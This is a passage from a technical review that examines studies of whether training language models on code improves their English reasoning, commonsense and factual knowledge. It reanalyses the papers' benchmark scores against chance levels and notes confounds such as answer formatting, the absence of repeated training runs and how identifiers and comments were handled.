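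This makes Kumar and Garrabrant's idea of building AI without a detailed model of human beings look harder to carry out. If knowledge about people behaves like knowledge of trivia, a developer who removed three quarters of the ordinary text would remove less than a third of the model's knowledge about people.

The code-only model still trained on a lot of English. If comments made up about a sixth of its data, as Song and colleagues found in StarCoder's files, it trained on more than 30 billion tokens of comments. The model with 75% code had about 25 billion tokens of comments and 50 billion of ordinary text. That is a little over twice as much English, but its knowledge score was about five times as high. Programmers seldom write about subjects such as rivers in their comments. Aryabumi and colleagues attribute the code-only model's failure to the lack of any source for such facts in its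 training data, and the comparison supports them.

### How far above chance was the code model?

Relative changes can mislead when a model can get a large part of the score by guessing. Aryabumi and colleagues also published absolute scores for their main training recipes. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code scored 44.7 on reasoning and 1.5 on knowledge, while a text-only model trained on 400 billion tokens scored 49.0 and 9.5.

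The chance level for the reasoning average depends on how many options each test offers.

| Options | Tests | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Two | BoolQ, PIQA, COPA, StoryCloze, WinoGrande | 50% |
| Three | Social IQa, CommitmentBank | 33.3% |
| Four | SciQ, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy | 25% |
| No fixed options | QuAC | Probably near 0 |

The ten tests with fixed options have an average chance level of 39.2%. Including QuAC, a set of conversations about a passage, lowers the average to about 35.6%. The code model was therefore 5.5 to 9.1 points above chance, and the text-only model 9.8 to 13.4 points above. On this estimate, the code model had between a half and two thirds of the text-only model's margin above chance in reasoning, but only 16% of the text-only model's knowledge score.

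The label "reasoning" fits these tests only loosely. PIQA, HellaSwag and Social IQa test commonsense, BoolQ and QuAC test reading comprehension, and SciQ and ARC-Easy ask about school science. Aryabumi and colleagues don't give the code model's score on each test, so its margin above chance could come from reading the supplied passages, from commonsense or from knowing a little science.

The margin may also make the code model look better than it is. At this size, the researchers left out any test on which one of the models did no better than guessing, and they don't list the tests that remained. If the code model could only guess at WinoGrande's ambiguous sentences, for example, WinoGrande would be left out of the average. A bias towards one answer can also raise a model's score. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ's validation set are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score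 about 12 points above chance without understanding the questions.

The absolute scores also conflict with the table of mixtures. The code model's score of 44.7 is only 8.8% below the text-only model's 49.0, but the table gives a gap of 18.3%. The text-only model in this comparison trained on twice as many tokens as the code model, which should have made the gap wider. The code model got a fifth of its tokens from markup, which includes Markdown, web pages and settings files. But markup raised the reasoning score by only 2.8% in a separate experiment, so without it the code model would have scored about 43.5, still only 11% below the text-only model.

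If both averages cover the same tests, the 18.3% figure implies that a text-only model scored about 53 after 200 billion tokens but only 49 after 400 billion, which is unlikely. The averages may cover different tests, or one of the figures may be wrong. The paper's text also gives the gain from an even mixture of code and text as 3.2%, while its table of scores implies 5.7%.

The discrepancy matters here because a drop of 18.3% from 49.0 would leave a score of 40.0, less than a point above chance on the ten tests with fixed options. The table's figure of 44.7 is probably safer, because most of the other percentages in the paper match that table. But the model that scored 44.7 was trained on Markdown as well as source code.

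### What did repository text add to a code model?

Aryabumi and colleagues also compared four models trained without a general text collection. One was trained only on source code. For the other three, they replaced some of the code with other data, keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. The scores below are estimates based on the assumption that the 44.7 belongs to the markup version, whose proportions match.

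| Replacement for part of the code | Tokens | Change in reasoning | Estimated reasoning score | Change in programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Baseline | 43.5 | Baseline |
| Markup (20%) | 40 billion | +2.8% | 44.7 | −15.7% |
| Issues, StackExchange and notebooks (5% each) | 30 billion | +6.3% | 46.2 | −9.4% |
| Synthetic Python problems (10%) | 20 billion | +9% | 47.4 | +44.9% |

Markdown made up 54% of the markup documents. If documents of every type were equally long, the markup version trained on about 22 billion tokens of Markdown, plus the visible text of some web pages. The rest was largely settings, data and style sheets, which contain few sentences.

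The version with issues, StackExchange posts and notebooks had 10 billion tokens of each. Issues and StackExchange posts are mostly prose, though both include code and error messages, so this version probably gained around 20 billion tokens of English. That is close to the amount in the markup version, yet its reasoning score rose more than twice as much.

The kind of English may explain the difference. Markdown files mostly describe software, while people use issues and StackExchange to ask and answer questions. Many of the reasoning tests also consist of questions. StackExchange covers subjects other than programming, too. This supports the earlier suggestion that issues helped StarCoderBase with reading comprehension, although Aryabumi and colleagues don't report the effect of issues alone or the scores on BoolQ and QuAC. The two versions differ by an estimated 1.5 points, and the paper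 doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the ranking could change if the models were retrained.

The synthetic problems helped most, and Aryabumi and colleagues credit the quality of the code. They started from 3.2 billion tokens of Python problems with formally verified solutions, so the model must have gone through the set about six times. But programming problems normally include a description of the task. If these did, the model also got a great deal of clear English next to code that did exactly what the English described. The researchers don't report how much of the set was English or how they generated the problems. If they used a language model trained on ordinary text, some of that model's command of English could have passed to the new model through the problems. Training a model on the same solutions with the English removed would show whether the code or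 the descriptions produced the gain.

The paper reports no knowledge scores for these versions, only the 1.5 for the model with markup. That score suggests that the model learned very few of the two quizzes' facts from Markdown documentation. A larger model might learn more from the same files. StarCoderBase, which scored 9 points above chance on MMLU, had 33 times as many parameters and trained on five times as many tokens.

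### Does code help a model that also gets text?

Aryabumi and colleagues trained the code model with markup on another 200 billion tokens, 90% of them ordinary text. Its reasoning score rose from 44.7 to 53.3 and its knowledge score from 1.5 to 9.5. The final model matched the text-only model on knowledge and beat it by 4.3 points on reasoning, although it had trained on less than half as much text. Code evidently prepared the model well for learning from text, but nearly all of its factual knowledge came from the text.

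The benefit for reasoning is less certain than the abstract suggests. The researchers finished training each model on 40 billion tokens of selected text, mathematics, code and example instructions, a phase called the cooldown. The table gives the scores before and after the cooldown.

| Training before the cooldown | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Knowledge before | Knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
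| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Half code, half text | 51.8 | 53.2 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| Half code, half text, then mostly text | 53.0 | 54.9 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Code, then mostly text | 53.3 | 52.1 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

The abstract's 8.2% improvement in reasoning is the gap between 49.0 and 53.0. After the cooldown, the same two recipes are 0.8 points apart, and the model that began with pure code has fallen behind the text-only model on both measures. This shows that a model can start with no code and end up about level with one that started with code. Code may still help reasoning, because a fifth of the cooldown data was code, and a small amount at the end may be enough. In another comparison, a cooldown with code raised the reasoning score by 3.6%, while one without code brought no gain.

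The researchers repeated the main recipes with 2.8-billion-parameter models. Knowledge scores nearly tripled, and the models that finished training on mostly text still beat the one trained on an even mixture. All of these recipes included ordinary text, so the results don't show how a code-only model would improve with size.

### Which skills improve and which get worse?

An average over 11 tests can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, looked at individual skills. For each mixture of text and code, they trained five models with 374 million parameters from random weights, each with a different random seed. The text came from C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and the code from GitHub files in The Pile.

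The researchers built the mixtures in two ways. In the first set, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, and code replaced text as its share rose from 0% to 90%. In the second, every model got 132 billion tokens of text, and the researchers added code until it made up as much as half of the data, which brought the total to as much as 264 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained text-only models on these larger totals.

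Three of the tests, COGS, COGS-vf and English Passivization, required further training on examples. In COGS, the model converts a sentence into a formal description of who did what. COGS-vf is a version with a simpler output format, in which "A child dropped the spoon in the soup" would become something like `drop(agent = child, theme = *spoon(nmod.in = *soup))`. The harder items put familiar phrases in new positions. For example, a test sentence might attach "in the soup" to the subject when it had followed only objects in the training examples. In the passivization test, the model turns "The nurse thanked my uncle near the lake" into "My uncle near the lake was thanked by the nurse". The other tests came from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, and the models got no solved examples for these.

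Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores on each test. For the first set of mixtures, the table shows the scores on those lines for a model trained with no code and one trained with 90% code.

| Test | No code | 90% code | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS-vf, familiar phrases in new positions | 18.6% | 31.8% | Near 0 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | 24.8% | 35.7% | About 14% |
| Passivization | 89.4% | 52.0% | Near 0 |
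| Finding the shared meaning of word parts | 36.4% | 28.0% | 25% |
| General knowledge | 24.6% | 17.0% | About 17% |
| Reasoning about fantasy situations | 55.2% | 51.0% | 50% |
| Working out implied answers | 52.0% | 50.8% | 50% |

The chance levels assume that the paper's sample questions have the usual number of options. If they do, the test detected almost no general knowledge in the model trained on 90% code, even though that model had also trained on 13 billion tokens of web text. Its score on implied answers is not evidence that code did harm, because the text-only model scored barely above chance.

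A straight line is also only a rough summary. Arithmetic scores peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. The reported fit statistics appear to be inverted, since the flattest trends have the values closest to a perfect fit. If so, the share of code explains only about a quarter of the variation in the general-knowledge scores.

The second set of mixtures gives a fairer comparison, because code didn't displace any text. At 50% code, the lines predict 24% on the hard COGS-vf items, against 15% for a model that got extra text in place of the code. For passivization, they predict 64% for the code mixture and 82% for the extra text. The models seem to have learned something from code about assigning roles such as "agent" and "theme", but it helped only when the output was a formula. Petty and colleagues separately checked whether the models closed brackets correctly and found that code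 hardly improved this, so it doesn't explain the gain on COGS-vf.

General knowledge got worse even in this second set, where all models had the same text, with the fitted line falling about 5 points between no code and 50% code. Petty and colleagues suspect that a smaller share of natural language weakens the tendencies a model needs for language tasks. A small model may also have too little capacity to learn both kinds of data well. In Aryabumi and colleagues' experiment, a model trained first on code and then mostly on text lost no knowledge relative to the text-only model, so the order of training may also matter.

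Across the BigBench tasks, adding code made the results more varied. On multiple-choice questions, when the total number of training tokens was fixed, it significantly improved the best quarter of the trends but not the average trend. Petty and colleagues conclude that adding code is helpful on balance, which is a stronger claim than these tests support. They left the comments in the code. They also trained no model on code alone, partly because a model trained on hardly any text would struggle to understand the questions.

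### Other experiments with mixtures

Earlier and later studies have mostly tested how much code to add to text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes models with 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters, trained on data in which Python replaced between 0% and 90% of the text, again with five seeds each. Scores on the natural-language tests stayed steady up to 50% Python. The steady scores are less impressive on tests that the models couldn't do anyway. On one set of questions about whether a statement follows from a passage, the larger models scored within 2 points of zero at every share of Python, and zero appears to be the score for guessing.

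*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pools results from many existing models and estimates that natural-language performance is best when code makes up 15% to 25% of the training data, close to the 25% in Aryabumi and colleagues' experiment. The pooled models differ in many other ways, but agreement between the two methods makes the estimate more credible. Fan and colleagues, who found opposite trends for physical and social commonsense, warn that conclusions from small models may not hold for larger ones.

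In the older PanGu comparison, reported in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, a model trained on text and code beat text-only models. That evidence now looks weaker, because Petty and colleagues calculated that the mixed model trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion. The extra training could account for some of the mixed model's lead. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) controls the code more closely by altering its layout, comments and wording, but it fine-tunes existing models, which already know English.

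Adding code to ordinary text and training on code alone have given very different results on bAbI-style puzzles. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, adding Python to C4 produced very large gains on the bAbI puzzles. The gains were less clear when Python was added to OSCAR, another web collection, probably because OSCAR already contained some code while C4's makers had filtered it out. Code seems to teach a model to keep track of changing situations, if the model can read the story. Uchiyama and colleagues' single-language models, which had no ordinary text and far less training, did badly on the same kind of puzzle.

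## Does training on a single programming language help with English tasks?

Training on one programming language makes a small model better at copying the format of solved examples. Uchiyama and colleagues' scores don't support their stronger conclusion that programming languages contain something that elicits logical inference. Nearly all of their code models beat their English models on two reasoning tests, but the best scores were no better than guessing on the first test and far worse than guessing on the second. When they trained two models on the first test's format, the English model scored higher.

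### Thirteen small models and two tests

Besides the ten single-language models, the researchers trained three from scratch on English text from Wikipedia and the web collections FineWeb and C4. All thirteen models use the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design. They trained each with the same settings on about 200 million tokens, which makes the comparison much fairer than the one between StarCoderBase and LLaMA.

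But they trained each model only once. Their published margins of error account for chance in the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. A second Python model, trained as the control for another experiment, scored 5% on bAbI where the first had scored 7%, so gaps of a point or two between languages mean little.

The first test, FLD, comes from Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*. Their software chains together basic rules of logic, such as "from A, and if A then B, conclude B", until it has a proof. It then replaces the letters with random statements and adds irrelevant facts that look similar. An invented question of this kind could read:

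- Facts: If the teapot sneezes, the lawyer is purple. The teapot sneezes. If the lawyer is tall, the teapot is purple.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer is purple.

The answer is PROVED. It would be DISPROVED if the hypothesis were "The lawyer is not purple". The software makes an UNKNOWN question by leaving out a fact that the proof needs, which in this example is that the teapot sneezes.

FLD normally asks for the proof as well as the label. Uchiyama and colleagues asked only for the label, because they expected small code models to be unable to write proofs and their testing software couldn't check proofs. A lucky guess therefore gets full credit. Morishita and colleagues found that even GPT-4, a strong model at the time, chose the right label for 52.4% of the questions but backed it with a correct proof for only 12.8%.

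The second test, bAbI, consists of puzzles like the one about Anna's keys, and the model has to produce the answer without a list of options.

### Are the scores better than guessing?

The table gives the results in percent. The figure for guessing on bAbI is the same rough estimate as in the HELM comparison.

| Training data | FLD | FLD with longer proofs | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 35 | 34 | 3 |
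| Python | 34 | 33 | 7 |
| C | 34 | 33 | 6 |
| C++ | 34 | 32 | 4 |
| HTML | 33 | 33 | 5 |
| JavaScript | 33 | 32 | 3 |
| OCaml | 32 | 31 | 5 |
| TypeScript | 30 | 29 | 3 |
| Erlang | 29 | 28 | 4 |
| Wikipedia | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| Java | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| FineWeb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | About 25 |

Haskell's 35% is the only FLD score that might look like a small success, but random guessing could explain it. The standard error is about 1 point, and if ten models all guessed at random, the best would score about 35% on average, or 1.5 standard errors above chance. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 35.8% in Morishita and colleagues' tests, but the similar scores don't show that the tiny Haskell model reasons as well as GPT-3.5.

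The version with longer proofs gives another reason to doubt that the code models were reasoning. It requires up to eight steps instead of three, which should lower the score of a model that works through the steps. The score of T5, which Morishita and colleagues fine-tuned on FLD, fell from 91.6% to 72.2%, while the code models' scores hardly changed.

The HTML result is also hard to reconcile with the claim about logic. Apart from embedded scripts, a web page describes a layout and has no loops or conditions, yet the HTML model did as well as those trained on JavaScript and C++. The Java model scored 5%, even though Java code has plenty of loops and conditions.

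A score that far below chance means the Java model usually failed to give a valid label. If every model guesses at random among the three labels when it gives a valid answer, its score is a third of its share of valid answers. By that estimate, the Java model answered in the right format about 15% of the time, the Wikipedia model 42%, the Erlang model 87% and the Python model almost always. The FLD column would then rank the models by how well they copied a format.

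The prompt probably favoured models trained on code. It sets out each question as a series of assignments, `$hypothesis$ =`, `$context$ =` and `$proof$ =`, and the model has to write one word in capitals after the last. Lines in which a short value follows an equals sign are much more common in programs than in web articles, so a model trained on code could continue the pattern without using any of the facts about the teapot.

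The scoring method may have widened the gap. When the FineWeb model gave a valid label and then kept writing, software that read only the first line would have accepted the answer. Comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the three labels would be better still, because it would show whether the code models had any advantage beyond following the answer format.

bAbI gives even less support for reasoning. In Anna's puzzle, half of all random choices between the drawer and the garden would be right, so a model that scores 7% must often fail to name a plausible place at all. StarCoderBase did far better on such puzzles, but it had much more training and also repository text, so its score doesn't show whether source files alone would be enough.

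Uchiyama and colleagues also tested whether the complexity of the code was linked to reasoning. They sorted Python files by how deeply their structures were nested, such as an "if" inside a loop, and trained a separate model on each group. The FLD score was 35% for the shallowest files, 33% for the middle group and 25% for the deepest. The model trained on the deepest files often produced long blanks, perhaps because programmers indent deeply nested lines with many spaces. This again looks like a difference in format, although the researchers suggest that some level of complexity may suit language learning best.

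### Larger models and logical symbols

Larger models trained on Python kept their lead on FLD but lost most of it on bAbI. The table compares training on Python with training on FineWeb for two sizes of GPT-2 and a small model with the LLaMA design.

| Model | FLD, Python | FLD, FineWeb | bAbI, Python | bAbI, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 774 million | 32% | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| LLaMA design, 774 million | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
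| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 32% | 0% | 5% | 4% |

When model size increased from 124 million to 774 million parameters, the FineWeb model's score on bAbI rose from zero to 6%, while the Python model's stayed at 7%. The advantage of code may therefore have been limited to very small models. However, these runs are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained on only 600 million tokens, less than half a token per parameter, and the researchers say they didn't search for the best training settings.

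They also replaced the English statements in FLD with formulas, thinking that a code model might reason better with a small, regular vocabulary. For example, a hypothesis about "hospitableness" and "the Eurasian" became B ⇒ ¬C, or "if B, then not C". The small Python model scored 33%, and the FineWeb model still scored zero. StarCoderBase had done far better with abstract symbols than with rules in English, so a model that can manipulate symbols may well benefit from formulas. The Python model's score is what we would expect if its answers did not depend on the facts in either version.

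### The result reversed after fine-tuning

Because the earlier scores were near chance, Uchiyama and colleagues fine-tuned larger Python and FineWeb models on 10,000 FLD questions and tested them on 500 others. This time the models had to write out a proof before giving the label. Both models saw the format in thousands of training examples, so the Python model's skill at copying it should have mattered much less.

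| Steps in the proof | Python | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% |
| 1 | 53% | 77% |
| 2 | 33% | 64% |
| 3 | 39% | 54% |
| No proof possible (UNKNOWN) | 17% | 17% |
| All questions | 34% | 50% |

The FineWeb model scored 16 points higher than the Python model overall, a gap of about five standard errors for a test of this length. A model that never answered UNKNOWN and picked one of the other two labels at random would get half of the provable questions right. The Python model never did clearly better than that, but the FineWeb model did much better on proofs of one or two steps, so it had probably learned some deduction, or at least a useful shortcut.

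The most likely reason is that FLD's facts are English sentences. The test requires no world knowledge, but a model still has to recognise the claim "the lawyer is purple" when it appears in different facts, and to recognise that "not" reverses it. The FineWeb model had been trained on far more English sentences before fine-tuning began. If this explanation is right, the Python model had learned too little English to benefit from the fine-tuning examples.

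Uchiyama and colleagues offer a different explanation, that some data may suit learning from examples in a prompt while other data suits later specialisation. The two explanations are compatible. Either way, the result goes against the idea that code gives a model a general head start in logic. But each model was trained only once, and another run with more Python might narrow the gap.

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* also compares ten programming languages, with about 12,000 examples of each, but its models were already trained on English, so any difference between the languages would show what code adds to English a model has already learned.

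### Entailment and paraphrase

The researchers also tested their thirteen models on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests. In its entailment tasks, a model judges whether one text follows from another. For example, "The bakery closes at noon on Mondays" implies that nobody can buy bread there on Monday afternoon. Models trained on code scored similarly to models trained on English.

All thirteen models may have been close to guessing on entailment, because they were tiny and had been trained on little data, so the code models' matching the English models' scores may not be impressive. Uchiyama and colleagues note that entailment requires commonsense, which may be hard to learn from code alone. They also did not fine-tune the models for these tasks.

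The scores differed much more on paraphrase, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, for example "How do I get wax out of a carpet?" and "What removes candle wax from a rug?" The models trained on Haskell, C4 and FineWeb had significantly higher F1 scores than the Wikipedia model. The researchers suggest that snippets of code in the web text helped. This may be true of FineWeb, but it can't explain the C4 model's score, because C4's makers filtered code out.

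F1 can also favor models that tend to answer yes. Here it combines the share of a model's yes answers that are right with the share of true paraphrases that it finds. If two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answers yes scores 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, and one that always answers no scores zero. The ranking could therefore reflect how often each model answers yes, rather than how well it recognizes paraphrases. Accuracy on an equal number of paraphrases and non-paraphrases would show whether it does.

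### Does the structure of code carry over to human language?

Code could still help with English in a way these tests don't measure, because programs and sentences both contain elements that depend on earlier ones. *Learning Music Helps You Read* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2020) tested whether training a model on one kind of sequence helps it with another.

The researchers trained an LSTM on Java. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They then froze the part that connects words with one another, let the model learn new word representations from Spanish text, and measured how well it predicted more Spanish. They removed all comments from the Java and gave every word in each language its own arbitrary number, so English words left in the names in the code could not help the model recognise Spanish ones.

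They measured success by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over all the words, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual word. A perplexity of 100 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words.

| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random Spanish words | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
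| Nested pairs of symbols | 171 |
| Pairs of symbols that can cross | 170 |
| Java without comments | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

On a logarithmic scale, which matches how error is measured in training, Java closed 56% of the gap between random words and Spanish, compared with 64% for Turkish and 78% for English. Java's benefit is large for only 9.5 million tokens of code, about a tenth as much data as the human languages had. Java evidently contains structure that a model can use for human language, even though it produced the worst code model on FLD.

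An artificial language in which each symbol appeared a second time some distance later helped just as much as one in which pairs of symbols nested inside each other like brackets. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to look back for a related token, rather than from anything like a grammar of clauses within clauses. The model still had to learn the meanings of words from Spanish afterwards.

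More recent evidence suggests the same, though it comes from training on brackets rather than code. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. Their main sequences were interleaved brackets, such as `( [ ) ]`. They then trained the models on web text, usually mixed with some code and mathematics, and tested them on ten sets of English questions.

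The warm-up raised the average score by 0.8 points for models with 500 million parameters, 1.4 points at 1 billion, 1.3 points at 3 billion and 0.6 points at 7 billion. A warm-up of the same length on ordinary text made almost no difference. At 3 billion parameters, the advantage lasted through 100 billion tokens of training, so the warm-up did more than speed up early training. The gain is still small compared with that model's average score of about 50%.

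Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign that the models had learned grammar from the brackets. Scores on a test of grammatical sentences improved reliably in only one of twelve comparisons. The models got better at finding and repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. Their scores on that task improved in all twelve comparisons, and reliably in seven of them. A different warm-up, in which a model only had to notice whether a symbol had appeared before, lowered the English scores by 7.2 points. The brackets therefore seem to help by teaching models to locate earlier items in a text.

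This skill could also explain the code models' FLD scores, since copying a label requires finding what came after `$proof$ =` in an earlier example. HellaSwag scores rose in all twelve comparisons, although brackets contain no information about everyday events. So a higher score on a commonsense test after training on code doesn't necessarily mean that the code taught the model any commonsense, because the model may just be making better use of the passage or of later training text.

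In one variant, Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the web text from the main training data, leaving 82% code and 18% mathematics. The benefit of the warm-up fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. Perhaps the code already provided the practice in looking back at earlier text, or perhaps the models had learned too little English for better retrieval to help. Both explanations could apply to Uchiyama and colleagues' models, which were also trained without web text.

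## Do comments, docstrings, identifiers or string literals supply the ability?

Identifiers and comments seem to help a small code model answer an English question in the right format. It's unclear whether they also teach reasoning, commonsense or facts, because the main experiment that removed them, by Uchiyama and colleagues, used models that never scored clearly above chance. Studies show that larger models use the English in names and comments, but most of those models had also trained on ordinary text.

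### One function in four versions

Uchiyama and colleagues trained four small models from scratch on Python. One was a control, trained on unedited files. For the other three, they used Python's own parser to take each file apart, then wrote it out again without its comments and docstrings. This is what the edit would do to the function that counts the nights until the first frost:

```python
def nights_until_frost(lows):
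    for night, low in enumerate(lows):
        if low < 0:
            return night
    raise ValueError('No frost in this forecast')
```

They trained one model on files like this. For another, they also shuffled the identifiers. Wherever a name occurred, they put in a name drawn at random from all those in the same file:

```python
def low(enumerate):
    for night, lows in night(ValueError):
        if nights_until_frost < 0:
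            return low
    raise lows('No frost in this forecast')
```

The English words are still there, but `night` no longer refers to anything in particular. A model could learn from this that "night" and "frost" occur in the same files, but not which value the function tests or returns.

For the last model, they replaced each name with eight random characters and used the same replacement throughout the file:

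```python
def Kq7vTz2M(x9LdRw_4):
    for B3nYpe8s, hJ6_uVaC in Wm5tGq0X(x9LdRw_4):
        if hJ6_uVaC < 0:
            return B3nYpe8s
    raise pZ8rNf1D('No frost in this forecast')
```

Here each use of a name still matches its definition, but the names contain no English. Both examples also change built-in names such as `enumerate`. This is an assumption, because the researchers' published sample contains no built-in names, though it does change names from imported libraries.

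| Training data | FLD | FLD with longer proofs | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Python | 34% | 34% | 5% |
| No comments or docstrings | 23% | 21% | 4% |
| No comments or docstrings, shuffled names | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No comments or docstrings, random names | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | About 25% |

### What the scores can show

The control model did no better than guessing, so the experiment can't show which part of the code teaches logic. As with the single-language models, the FLD scores mainly reflect how often each model gave one of the three allowed answers. Assuming those valid answers were random guesses, the scores imply that the control almost always gave a valid answer and the model without comments did so about 69% of the time. The two models with altered names hardly ever did.

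A model trained on code without comments kept most of its ability to follow English instructions and examples, though Uchiyama and colleagues had expected it to lose that ability. Comments and docstrings therefore can't be the only source. Names, keywords and strings were evidently enough for a model to detect that a short value follows `$proof$ =` in each solved example.

The model trained on shuffled names failed even though its files were full of English words, so the words are not enough without programmers' consistent use of them. The researchers conclude that a model learns meaning from the connections within code and can apply it to logic. A simpler explanation is that the model trained on shuffled names never learned to copy. Shuffling gave it much less practice at finding and repeating an earlier name, and it would need that skill to copy an answer label.

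Copying can't be the whole explanation, however, because random names also give a model plenty of practice at copying. The only way to predict the second `hJ6_uVaC` is to find the first one and repeat it. The model trained on code with random names still scored zero on FLD, which suggests that consistent structure without English words is not enough either. It may have seen too few English words to understand a prompt written in English.

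But random names also waste a lot of training. A new eight-character name drawn from 63 possible characters carries about 48 bits (8 × log₂ 63) that no model can learn to predict. The tokenizer also breaks such names into several meaningless pieces. If half of a file's tokens belong to names, and a typical name grows from two tokens to six, the file doubles in length and 200 million tokens cover only half as much code. The model may have failed as much because of this wasted training as because it lacked English.

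In Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's experiment, training on Java with no English in it still helped a model predict Spanish. That model had a chance to learn the Spanish words before it was tested, while the one trained on random names was tested on an English question without a chance to learn English words first. Code without English may therefore teach something useful that FLD can't detect in a newly trained model.

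The bAbI scores add very little evidence. All four are far below what guessing would achieve, and the one-point drop when comments are removed is smaller than the gap between the researchers' two models trained on unedited Python.

### Did removing the comments cause the drop?

The fall from 34% to 23% on FLD is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions, but it could have causes other than the missing comments. Uchiyama and colleagues trained each model only once. Regenerating the files without comments also changed their layout, for example by adding brackets around groups of returned values, and they didn't train a control model on reformatted files that kept their comments. Small differences in the data can change the score a lot, since the model they trained on deeply nested Python files scored 25% even with comments included.

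Comments make up about a fifth of the tokens in Python files, so removing them also means that a model trained on the same number of tokens gets about a quarter more code. The extra code might partly make up for losing the comments.

The experiment also lacked a model trained on files with comments but without meaningful names. Comments often repeat words from the names around them, so either source alone might be enough. The experiment therefore can't show whether names are essential or matter only when comments are missing.

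### String literals remained in every version

Uchiyama and colleagues left string literals unchanged, so the error message in the frost function is the same in every version. Their sample file also keeps strings such as `'remove'` and `'continue'`. The version with random names was meant to cut the model off from natural language, but it still contained some complete English sentences, as well as keywords such as `if`, `not` and `return`.

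The model with random names failed, so literals and keywords alone were not enough at this scale. If literals take up 3% of the text, as they do in the Eclipse code that Deissenboeck and Pizka measured, 200 million tokens contain only about 6 million tokens of literals, including numbers. At the same rate, SantaCoder would have trained on about 7 billion, counting repeated passes. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what a model could learn from a thousand times as many literals.

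The experiment also cannot show whether literals helped the models that did better, since none of the four trained on files without them. FLD and bAbI do not test knowledge of facts about the world, which is what literals are most likely to teach. For example, a list that pairs Kenya with Nairobi might help a model with a geography quiz.

### How larger models use the words in names

Larger models clearly use the English in names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) changed the names in programs and measured the effect on existing models. Their anonymous version would rename the frost function `func0` and its input `para0`. Their confusing version would use names from an unrelated program, so the function might become `items_until_discount(prices)` but still look for the first night below zero.

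| Task | Model | Original names | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a description fits the code | LLaMA 3 (70B) | 94.0% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| Judging whether a description fits the code | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| Describing the code in a sentence (ROUGE-L) | DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Completing the code | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |

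Guessing would give 50% on the first two rows. ROUGE-L measures how closely a description matches a human-written one in words and word order.

The 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder is the most relevant model, because it started from random weights and trained mostly on code. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it to describe programs, and its score fell by almost two fifths, from 22.2, when the names in the code were made anonymous. Fine-tuning on anonymous code raised the score for such code to only 17.9. The model evidently took many of the words in its descriptions from the names.

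This weakens one piece of evidence about SantaCoder, that it wrote docstrings almost as well as StarCoderBase. A model can write much of the description of a function called `nights_until_frost` by rewording its name. In another test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5's descriptions scored 18.8 for intact code and still scored 15.0 after the researchers shuffled all the tokens in each program. A model can therefore get much of the score by using words on the right topic.

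Names can also mislead a model about what a program does. When a program that computed an average deviation used names such as `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 completed it with code that counted even and odd numbers. But names mattered little when the rest of the code determined the answer. In a test of whether models could identify a variable's type, renaming the variable changed scores by at most about 3 points.

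All of these tasks concern code, even when the answer is in English. They show how a trained model uses the words in identifiers, but not whether it learned those words from identifiers, comments or prose.

### Training on code without its real names

In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data that included code with hidden names. They replaced up to 90% of the names in a file with placeholders such as `VAR_3` and `FUNC_0`, and hid the names of imported libraries in about a quarter of the samples. Of the 272 billion training tokens, 30 billion were code with hidden names, and another 58 billion were pairs of the same program with and without its real names. They trained the comparison models on additional passes through ordinary code instead.

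Hiding names improved results on every programming task. For the largest models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 10.8% to 14.8% on BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, and from 16.7% to 23.6% on a test in five programming languages. The gain was smaller when the models wrote short English summaries of code changes, where ROUGE-L rose from 35.1 to 36.6.

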